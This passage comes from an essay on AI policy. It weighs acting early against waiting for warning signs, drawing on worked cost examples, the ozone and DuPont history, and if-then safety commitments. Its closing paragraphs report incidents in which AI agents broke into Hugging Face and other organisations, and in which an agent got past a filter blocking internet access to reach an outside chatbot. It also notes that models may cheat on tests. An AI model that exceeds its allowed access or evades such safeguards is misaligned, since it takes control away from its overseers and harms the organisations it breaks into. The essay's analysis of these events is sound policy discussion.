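A person can act on an argument before anyone is sure of it, or wait for something to happen. Suppose there is a 5% risk of losing 100 units of whatever people value, so the expected loss is 5. Giving up 2 units now would halve the risk. The total expected loss would then be 2 + 2.5, or 4.5, which is slightly less than the 5 expected from doing nothing.

Now suppose that a warning sign always comes before the disaster. The sign appears 10% of the time, so half of the signs are false alarms. Someone who waits spends the 2 units only if the sign appears, or 0.2 on average. If acting then still halves the loss, the total is 0.2 + 2.5, or 2.7, and waiting is clearly better. But if acting then removes only a tenth of the loss, the total is 0.2 + 4.5, or 4.7, and acting at once would have been better.

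| Policy | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.0 |
| Act now | 4.5 |
| Wait for the sign, when late action still halves the loss | 2.7 |
| Wait for the sign, when late action removes a tenth of it | 4.7 |
| Spend 0.3 preparing, then wait, so that late action halves the loss | 3.0 |

If the sign always comes and people always act on it, waiting is the better choice in this example as long as late action removes more than 14% of the loss, which seems easy to achieve. But if the sign came before only one disaster in five, late action that halved the loss would prevent a tenth of the losses overall, and waiting would again cost 4.7. The result would be the same if the sign always came but people spent the available time arguing about whether it was one, as Yudkowsky expects. The NASA software that treated the ozone readings as errors is a small example of a sign going unrecognized.

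The last row is the most useful for anyone who can't decide. Losses are much smaller if people prepare a little in advance, so that a late response still works, than if they either act fully now or wait unprepared. In the ozone case, the preparation was a decade of chemistry. The 0.3 is invented, and nobody knows whether a modest effort now could keep a late response to dangerous AI effective.

### The same choice in AI policy

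The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on thin evidence, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance too fast for them to respond. In weighing these risks, they can ask how likely a clear sign of danger is and how much anyone could still do after seeing it.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell address the first of these in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They object to politicians and companies who demand a high standard of evidence before any regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s used similar language to delay action. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for proof may depend on them to supply it. The paper therefore proposes 15 goals for regulation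 meant to produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document their systems and report incidents.

The comparison with tobacco has a weakness. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies were denying it. The evidence that advanced AI will escape control is much thinner, and someone who says so isn't necessarily stalling. But thin evidence is no reason to oppose rules that uncover evidence. Such rules are fairly cheap and make a real warning sign harder to miss, and a sceptic who expects them to find nothing alarming should welcome a record of that.

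Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a way to decide in advance how to respond to a warning sign. A company or government commits to having certain safeguards in place if an AI gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the AI if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to ensure that customers couldn't easily get it to do so.

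This arrangement suits people who disagree about the danger, because a sceptic who thinks the ability will never appear gives up nothing by signing. It also avoids embarrassment. Grace observes that someone who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't look frightened, and that people who have promised to leave when the alarm rings can do so without seeming more afraid than anyone else.

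DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, made a promise of this kind in the 1970s, advertising that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that the gases endangered health by depleting ozone. In early March 1988, nearly three years after the discovery of the ozone hole, senators asked it to keep its word, and its chairman answered that the evidence was not good enough. Later that month a large scientific panel reported that ozone was falling over much of the world, and DuPont announced that it would phase the gases out. The promise did some good, since the senators could quote it. But "reputable evidence" was vague, and DuPont, which had the most to lose, decided what counted as reputable.

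AI companies are in the same position. They choose the abilities that trigger their safeguards, run many of the tests themselves, and can rewrite the conditions. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions also mostly concern what a model can do, so a model may stay below every threshold for weapons and hacking and still cheat on the tests.

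Incidents were the main reason leading companies paused some of their work in 2026. None of them had paused in response to the open letter of March 2023, which relied on argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed its largest planned run until late August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

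Here the signs came early, the damage was limited and the companies responded within weeks, which is how waiting for warning signs is supposed to work. But the pauses were short, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much risk the pauses removed. The signs also kept coming. In September another OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the company itself decides when that condition is met.
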